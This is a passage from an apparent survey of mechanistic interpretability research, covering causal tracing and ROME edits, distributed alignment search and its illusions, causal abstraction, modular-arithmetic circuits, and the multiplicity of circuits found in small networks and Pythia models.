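Khadka also ran a more demanding test, comparing each MechRL circuit with the same number of top-ranked edges from EAP-IG. MechRL's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours, so the policy adds something to the ranking it starts from. But ACDC found smaller circuits than MechRL on nine of ten behaviours at a faithfulness of about 0.9, for example 84 edges against 464 on greater-than. The exception was naming capitals, where ACDC reached a faithfulness of only 0.72. Khadka left out induction because the search could find a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small only when given about 16,000 candidate edges, half of the whole graph.

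## Fact locating and subspace patching

Most of the tests so far remove part of a model and measure the damage. Other researchers change a few internal values or weights and check whether the model gives a particular new answer. Later experiments showed that a successful edit is not reliable evidence of where the model stored the original fact. For example, an edit that makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris may not have changed the place where the model stored "Seattle".

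### Causal tracing and the first fact edits

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact about a subject. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researcher adds enough noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" that the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but resets one hidden state $h$ (the residual stream at one token and layer) to its value from the run without noise.

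The effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late-layer states at the last token of the prompt had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. More surprisingly, restoring an earlier state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

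The researchers also repeated the restoration while holding the MLP layers at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers still did. The information therefore seems to pass through the MLP layers in between. They proposed that middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and output facts about the subject, which attention heads later copy to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

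To test this account, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the layer's activation at the end of the subject's name, and the value $v$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \text{so that } \hat W k = v .$$

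Here $C$ describes the layer's typical keys and limits the disturbance to other facts, and the vector $\Lambda$ supplies the required change. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new, false answer in almost every case and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing.

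ROME therefore works as an editing method. Meng and colleagues also took it as evidence about where facts are stored. Of the tokens and layers they tried, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where the traces had been strongest on average.

### Edits away from the traced layer

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where that fact's trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing trace strength with edit success for each fact. Averages across facts can't test it, because traces and edits could both peak in the middle layers even if the facts with strong traces there were no easier to edit there.

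They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it knew. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and made ROME edits in nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}} .$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between trace and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but edits inside that range still changed those facts. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8 per cent.

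That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the rewrite scores left little variation for a trace to explain. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every other tested layer except the last, so the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mostly the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But the high scores also weaken the argument from editing to location, because if an edit succeeds in almost any layer, its success in the traced layer is hardly evidence that the fact was there.

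Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit: erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gave under noise, and forcing the right answer in spite of the noise. They used four editing methods, some of which changed five layers at once. The choice of layer explained less of the variance in these experiments, 58.5 per cent on average, and the trace never added more than 3.2 points. The relation was clearest when they forced the right answer under noise, the edit most like causal tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts and for scores based on paraphrases.

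Defenders of localisation still have a good case that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, even if it doesn't show where to intervene. Hase and colleagues themselves think this may be true. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. And if any middle layer can hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, a fact's trace need not identify the best middle layer for editing it.

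However, that last defence leaves tracing as the only evidence for location. Tracing is also less precise than a single-layer result suggests, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues restored five in their main experiments.

### Patching a single direction

Restoring a hidden state restores everything in it. To isolate one feature, such as which of two names came first, researchers can patch a single direction of the activation instead. Let $b$ be the activation on the base prompt (the one the model is running), $s$ the activation on the source prompt and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

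$$b' = b + (v\cdot s - v\cdot b)\,v .$$

This gives $b'$ the source's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns it by gradient descent. DAS rotates the activation space, swaps the first $k$ coordinates between the two prompts and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, until the swaps change the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. With $k = 1$, DAS learns a single direction. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

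Since DAS selects directions for their effect on the output, the effect alone is weak evidence that the model uses them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a direction can succeed for the wrong reason. A case with two coordinates is enough. The first coordinate carries the concept but never affects the output. The second determines the output but is 0 on both prompts. The base activation is $(-1, 0)$, the source is $(1, 0)$ and the learned direction is $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then

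$$v\cdot s - v\cdot b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2, \qquad b' = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1).$$

| What is patched | Result | Output (second coordinate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch changes the output through a pathway that neither prompt used. The prompts differ in the first coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, and the patch transfers that difference to the second, which they call dormant. Patching the whole activation replaces more but has no effect on the output.

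This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and its second matrix maps their activations to a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. If the residual stream carries a concept, the neuron activations will usually vary with it somewhere in those dimensions. Some other direction in the neuron space will be able to push the output the right way, and DAS only has to combine the two.

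### An illusory direction and a faithful one

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in the indirect object circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for which name came first, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 read it. MLP layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find the position signal in that MLP layer and, separately, in the residual stream just after it. They measured how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names, where a drop of 100 per cent means the average difference is zero.

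| What is patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers that become the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

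The MLP direction behaves like the two-coordinate example. Patching it has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole layer has no such effect, and removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts. The most telling result is that the researchers could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, in which the model can't have learned to keep the position signal.

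The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Every part of the residual stream connects to something later in the model, so here the researchers removed the part that the name movers' queries can't read. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to it, as the circuit predicts. DAS had therefore found a faithful direction in the residual stream, despite finding an illusory one in an adjacent location.

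The same mechanism may explain why edits work in the wrong layers. Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP layer. They then showed mathematically that a ROME edit resembles an intervention on one direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. That intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001 without the disconnected part. ROME can therefore open a new path through an MLP layer whether or not the layer held the fact, which is acceptable for an edit because edits are supposed to change the model.

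Their experiments suggest several checks for a direction found by optimisation:

- Remove the part that can't affect later layers and patch again.
- Compare the result with a patch of the whole component.
- Measure whether ordinary prompts differ along the part that affects the output, or only along the disconnected part.
- Search in the residual stream where possible, because every update at that position passes through it.
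- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Activations vary naturally in directions that later layers ignore, so including some of this variation does not by itself make a direction suspect.

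Wu and colleagues used a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper to show that the removal check can reject a good direction. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the faithful direction and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ as the illusory one. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching $h_3$ gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of $h_3$, leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the patch gave only 1.8.

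That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With the vector rescaled, the patch gives 5 and $h_3$ passes. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller.) The illusory direction now passes too, so the check can't distinguish them in this example. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same one, $(0, 2, 1)$. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain.

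Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. A fall in logit difference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

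The factual experiment also trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. Wu and colleagues would instead train each direction on many examples and test it on different ones.

When they repeated the search for the position signal, they got nearly the same numbers. Swaps in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for swaps in the MLP layer. They found that no single head in layer 8 carried enough of the signal to change any answers, although leaving out 8.6 or 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, did the most harm.

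The two sides agree about where DAS works on this task but disagree about what an explanation must describe. Makelov and colleagues think it must describe the pathway the model uses in an ordinary run. Wu and colleagues count a direction that reliably controls the output as part of the network's causal structure, even if its effect normally cancels out. Makelov and colleagues accept that such cancellation is possible in principle. In the toy network, rotating the hidden layer even swaps the roles of the faithful and illusory directions, so the distinction between them depends on treating heads and MLP layers as the natural units. Makelov and colleagues still think cancellation is unlikely in real models, because their argument would put such a direction in nearly every MLP layer that a signal bypasses.

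The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues' view of what MLP layer 8 has learned. But their examples don't show that DAS would mislead a careful researcher. In one example, few answers changed, and the other used a training set of only one pair.

### Causal abstraction and flexible maps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of activation swaps that produce the answer predicted by a proposed algorithm. The measure comes from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched. The algorithm first computes $L$, whether the first pair matches, then $R$, whether the second does, and answers yes if $L = R$. On the base input (A, A, B, B), both pairs match, so the answer is yes. On the source input (A, C, B, B), $L$ is false.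 An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input with the source's value of $L$, which changes the answer to no. If some part of the network plays the role of $L$, replacing its activations on the base input with those from the source input should also change the network's answer to no.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

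$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network $N$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Researchers often treat high IIA as enough. For instance, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states that high IIA means the hypothesis "is faithfully implemented".

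The requirement leaves open which translations are allowed. DAS permits only rotations of the activation space, which assumes that the network encodes each variable along straight directions. There is growing evidence that networks encode some information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any invertible function, which they call an alignment map. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

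- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the map can separate each activation into the value of the algorithm's variable and the identity of the input. After a swap, the inverse map receives a new combination of the two and can return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

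The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so the researchers also trained some. On the matching task, a nonlinear map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a small network with random weights. In a trained network, rotations had worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network computes $L$ and $R$. With the nonlinear map, that difference disappeared. However, an algorithm that first copies the first object stayed at about 50 per cent under every map, which the researchers attribute to maps that were too small.

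They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in untrained models of every size, and aligned well even with fully trained models that were too small to do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

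### Limits on the maps

One answer to this result is to require that the map generalise. The theorem's perfect map amounts to extreme overfitting, and when Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names that had not occurred in training, its accuracy was low. New prompts alone are not a sufficient test, since the same maps did well on unseen prompts with familiar names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for deciding which translations to allow. They point to an older debate in philosophy, where critics objected that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is acceptable, almost anything implements almost any computation.

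A false match can still generalise, as the MLP direction of Makelov and colleagues did to new names and templates. A network with random weights is a useful additional control, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for interpretability methods in general. It would have exposed both the MLP direction and the nonlinear maps as false matches.

Another answer is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. A search restricted in this way can fail, so its successes are more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search with Boundless DAS for the carried digit in addition. On 64 held-out pairs of problems, the best swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in another. But linear maps will miss any variable that the network encodes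 in another way, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear maps can also mislead. In its thought experiment, a model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. It also has a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but that neuron has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron and the direction that controls the verb into one feature. Swapping that feature between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender. The model normally uses this verb direction, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier illusion. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such features with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

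In the thought experiment, an ordinary run is enough to refute the gender explanation, because the model still continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". An ordinary run would not expose a false link between a concept and an output that normally vary together, as the order of the names and the model's answer did in MLP layer 8.

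## When several explanations fit the same network

Mechanistic explanations are easiest to check in small networks trained on arithmetic, because a researcher can run these networks on every possible input. The best-understood transformer does modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network only memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

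### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/P$. The network then works in three steps:

1. The token vectors supply $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$ for the two numbers $a$ and $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

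$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights score every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. For 10 + 3 modulo 12 with $k = 1$, each unit is 30 degrees, so the two angles are 300 and 90 degrees. The second step gives a cosine of $0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$ and a sine of $-0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which represents 1.

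With this frequency alone, the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. With a second frequency, $k = 5$, each unit is 150 degrees and the same neighbours score −0.87. When the network adds the two scores, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and the best wrong answers (3 and 11) score 1. The network trained modulo 113 used five frequencies.

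Both the weights and the behaviour support this account. The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The predicted function of $a+b$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in activity along each direction. The loss halved when Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions of MLP activity, and rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing, when they removed only those ten. The formula leaves out about 5 per cent of the variation in the logits, and on balance that part makes the predictions slightly worse.

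The explanation also accounts for the delayed jump. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits at earlier stages of training. From about pass 1,400 onward, this increasingly harmed the answers on the training pairs, although performance on new pairs did not improve until about pass 9,400. The mechanism was therefore developing while the memorised answers still masked its effect.

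### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a very similar network can solve the task differently. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer and used the method just described, which they call the clock. In Model A they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the attention heads could add the two token vectors but not help multiply them. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so someone who looked only at the token vectors would have explained both in the same way.

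If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$ on a circle, their midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the angle we want, or directly opposite. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. With $t = w(a+b)/2$, this gives approximately

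$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos(w(a+b)),$$

and the same trick on a rotated copy gives the sine. The two methods therefore score an answer $c$ as follows:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second method has its name because the midpoints lie inside the circle, where each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Its extra factor leads to a prediction that can separate the two accounts. In the pizza, the strength of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, while in the clock it does not. On a 12-hour dial with $k=1$, the right answer scores:

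| Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and contains no information about the answer. A network that uses the pizza algorithm needs several circles to cover such cases.

Model A's logits depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs, and Model B's did not. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular differences. They also checked how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two token vectors. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors, which treats both inputs alike, so the two responses should be the same. Their average similarity was 0.99 in Model A and 0.33 in Model B.

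On each isolated circle of Model A, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained 75 per cent. A researcher who knew only the clock formula could have taken it for a decent but incomplete explanation, because 75 per cent looks poor only when compared with the pizza formula's result.

The two accounts do not cover every network that learns to add. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with varying amounts of attention, and only 34 per cent met the team's strict standard for circular token vectors. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

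It is also debatable whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after several suitable divisions are enough to identify it. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the possible answers, and together the frequencies leave one. This description fits both networks but omits the multiplication in one and the absolute values in the other.

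### Three accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine by a rule that can always be undone. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers have explained networks trained on such groups in three ways.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda generalised the clock in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). One can represent each element $a$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. According to their account, the network scores an answer $c$ by

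$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by the angle $wa$, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's score.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about networks trained on rearrangements. They found that these networks sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first object to fifth place. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and further checks of this kind narrow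 them down to one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third account in 2024 that draws on both, and compared the three by using each to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Suppose an explanation describes one part of every logit, and algebra shows that the rest can shift a logit by at most $\varepsilon$. If the described part puts the right answer ahead by more than $2\varepsilon$, the network must answer correctly, and this can be established without running it on that input. A poor explanation leaves a large $\varepsilon$, which reduces the guaranteed accuracy to nothing. Their account guaranteed high accuracy for many of the networks they trained, while neither earlier account gave a useful guarantee.

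Such a bound is stricter than the average scores in causal scrubbing because it takes the worst case for everything the explanation omits, and errors can't cancel. But it is better at supporting an explanation than at refuting one, since a proof may fail because the explanation is wrong or because the algebra was too crude.

An unsuitable mathematical tool can also hide an explanation. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed harder to interpret than networks that add, because their weights appeared to involve nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, using the version of Fourier analysis that suits multiplication, and found only a few frequencies. The network turns multiplication into addition by writing numbers as powers, whose exponents the clock can add. Modulo 7, for instance, $3^2 = 2$ and $3^4 = 4$,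 so $2 \times 4 = 3^{2+4} = 3^6 = 1$.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In these arithmetic tasks, researchers could compare only the explanations that someone had thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could search systematically for all candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

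A network can compute XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ. When A and B are both true, "A or B" is true in the first algorithm, while both intermediate values in the second are false. To explain the network mechanistically, researchers have to identify which algorithm it runs and where.

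Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies, one of which starts by finding the circuit. They ran every subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. To interpret a circuit, they divided each neuron's activations into a low and a high range so that the neuron acted as a logic gate consistent with the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

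The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange intervention accuracy to look for neurons that act as its intermediate values. In this example, the researchers tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR within the permitted depth and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each formula. Sutter and colleagues later proved that sufficiently flexible maps can match any algorithm to a network, but these placements needed no such flexibility because each only assigned groups of neurons to logic gates.

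The totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. For example, a perfect circuit with one harmless extra edge counts as another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate either.

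They repeated the search on many networks trained to compute various gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. Training one network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Spare capacity is probably part of the cause, and a network that must use its neurons for many purposes may allow fewer explanations of each one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

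### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. In four conditions, all the words came from a single band, based on how common they were in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. The researchers ran three ACDC searches per condition on each model, drawing new words each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

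The circuits for rare and common words looked like different mechanisms. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether the difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues separated the edges that occurred in all five conditions (the universal core) from those that occurred in only one. They then added one band's own edges to the core and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If the edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band.

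| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Overlap here means the Jaccard index. Edges that the search selected only for rare words helped nearly as much with common words. The universal core alone was not enough, and in the largest model it retained only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges that occurred in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

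Most of the structural variation was unrelated to word frequency. Three searches on the same frequency band of the largest model agreed on only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges, yet each circuit worked as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC returns one of many equivalent subgraphs, and that small differences in the data determine which one.

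A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits transferred well between bands, and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not larger this time, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

### Keeping the component or keeping the edge

The result depends on how one tests a circuit. In an edge-level test, only the connections in the circuit carry their normal values. In a source-level test, a component with at least one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level testing raised the accuracy of the universal core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, so a core that barely works by itself can look almost complete.

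Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for the indirect object circuit, where the score rose when they tested edges instead of nodes. They measured the gap between the logits of two names, which grows when a circuit omits edges that suppress the right name. The copying study counted how often the right word ranked first in the whole vocabulary. Either test can therefore give the higher score, depending on the circuit and the measure, but only the edge-level test examines the specific edges proposed as part of a circuit.

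### A control with two known mechanisms

A test that never detects specialised circuits would also have produced these results. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired copying but not table lookup, and removing MLP layers did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the network.

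The method found the difference in these six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges particular to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect a large difference. But a division between attention and MLP layers is about as large as such differences get, so two similar copying mechanisms would be harder to tell apart.

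Other evidence for a single mechanism is weaker. Each circuit's own band had a small advantage, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, that disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, so there was little left to measure. With mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant.

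In another test, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and the models with more than 70 million parameters produced the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already hold the answer, so the result is only weak evidence about how the models compute that answer.

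The circuits were also not fully interchangeable in the largest model. Circuits for rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The smaller circuits probably omit edges that help with harder words.

### Why Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable

Mahale found that different circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable. This may be partly because the task involves several kinds of heads, backup heads, and possibly a different algorithm for each order of the names, whereas copying a repeated sequence relies mainly on one well-known mechanism.

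The range of methods probably matters more. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, one kind of ablation and one threshold per model, and varied only the words. Mahale varied the scoring method, the ablation, the measure of quality and the circuit size, so the circuits ranged from ten edges to 10,000. A ten-edge circuit can hardly replace one that includes much of the model.

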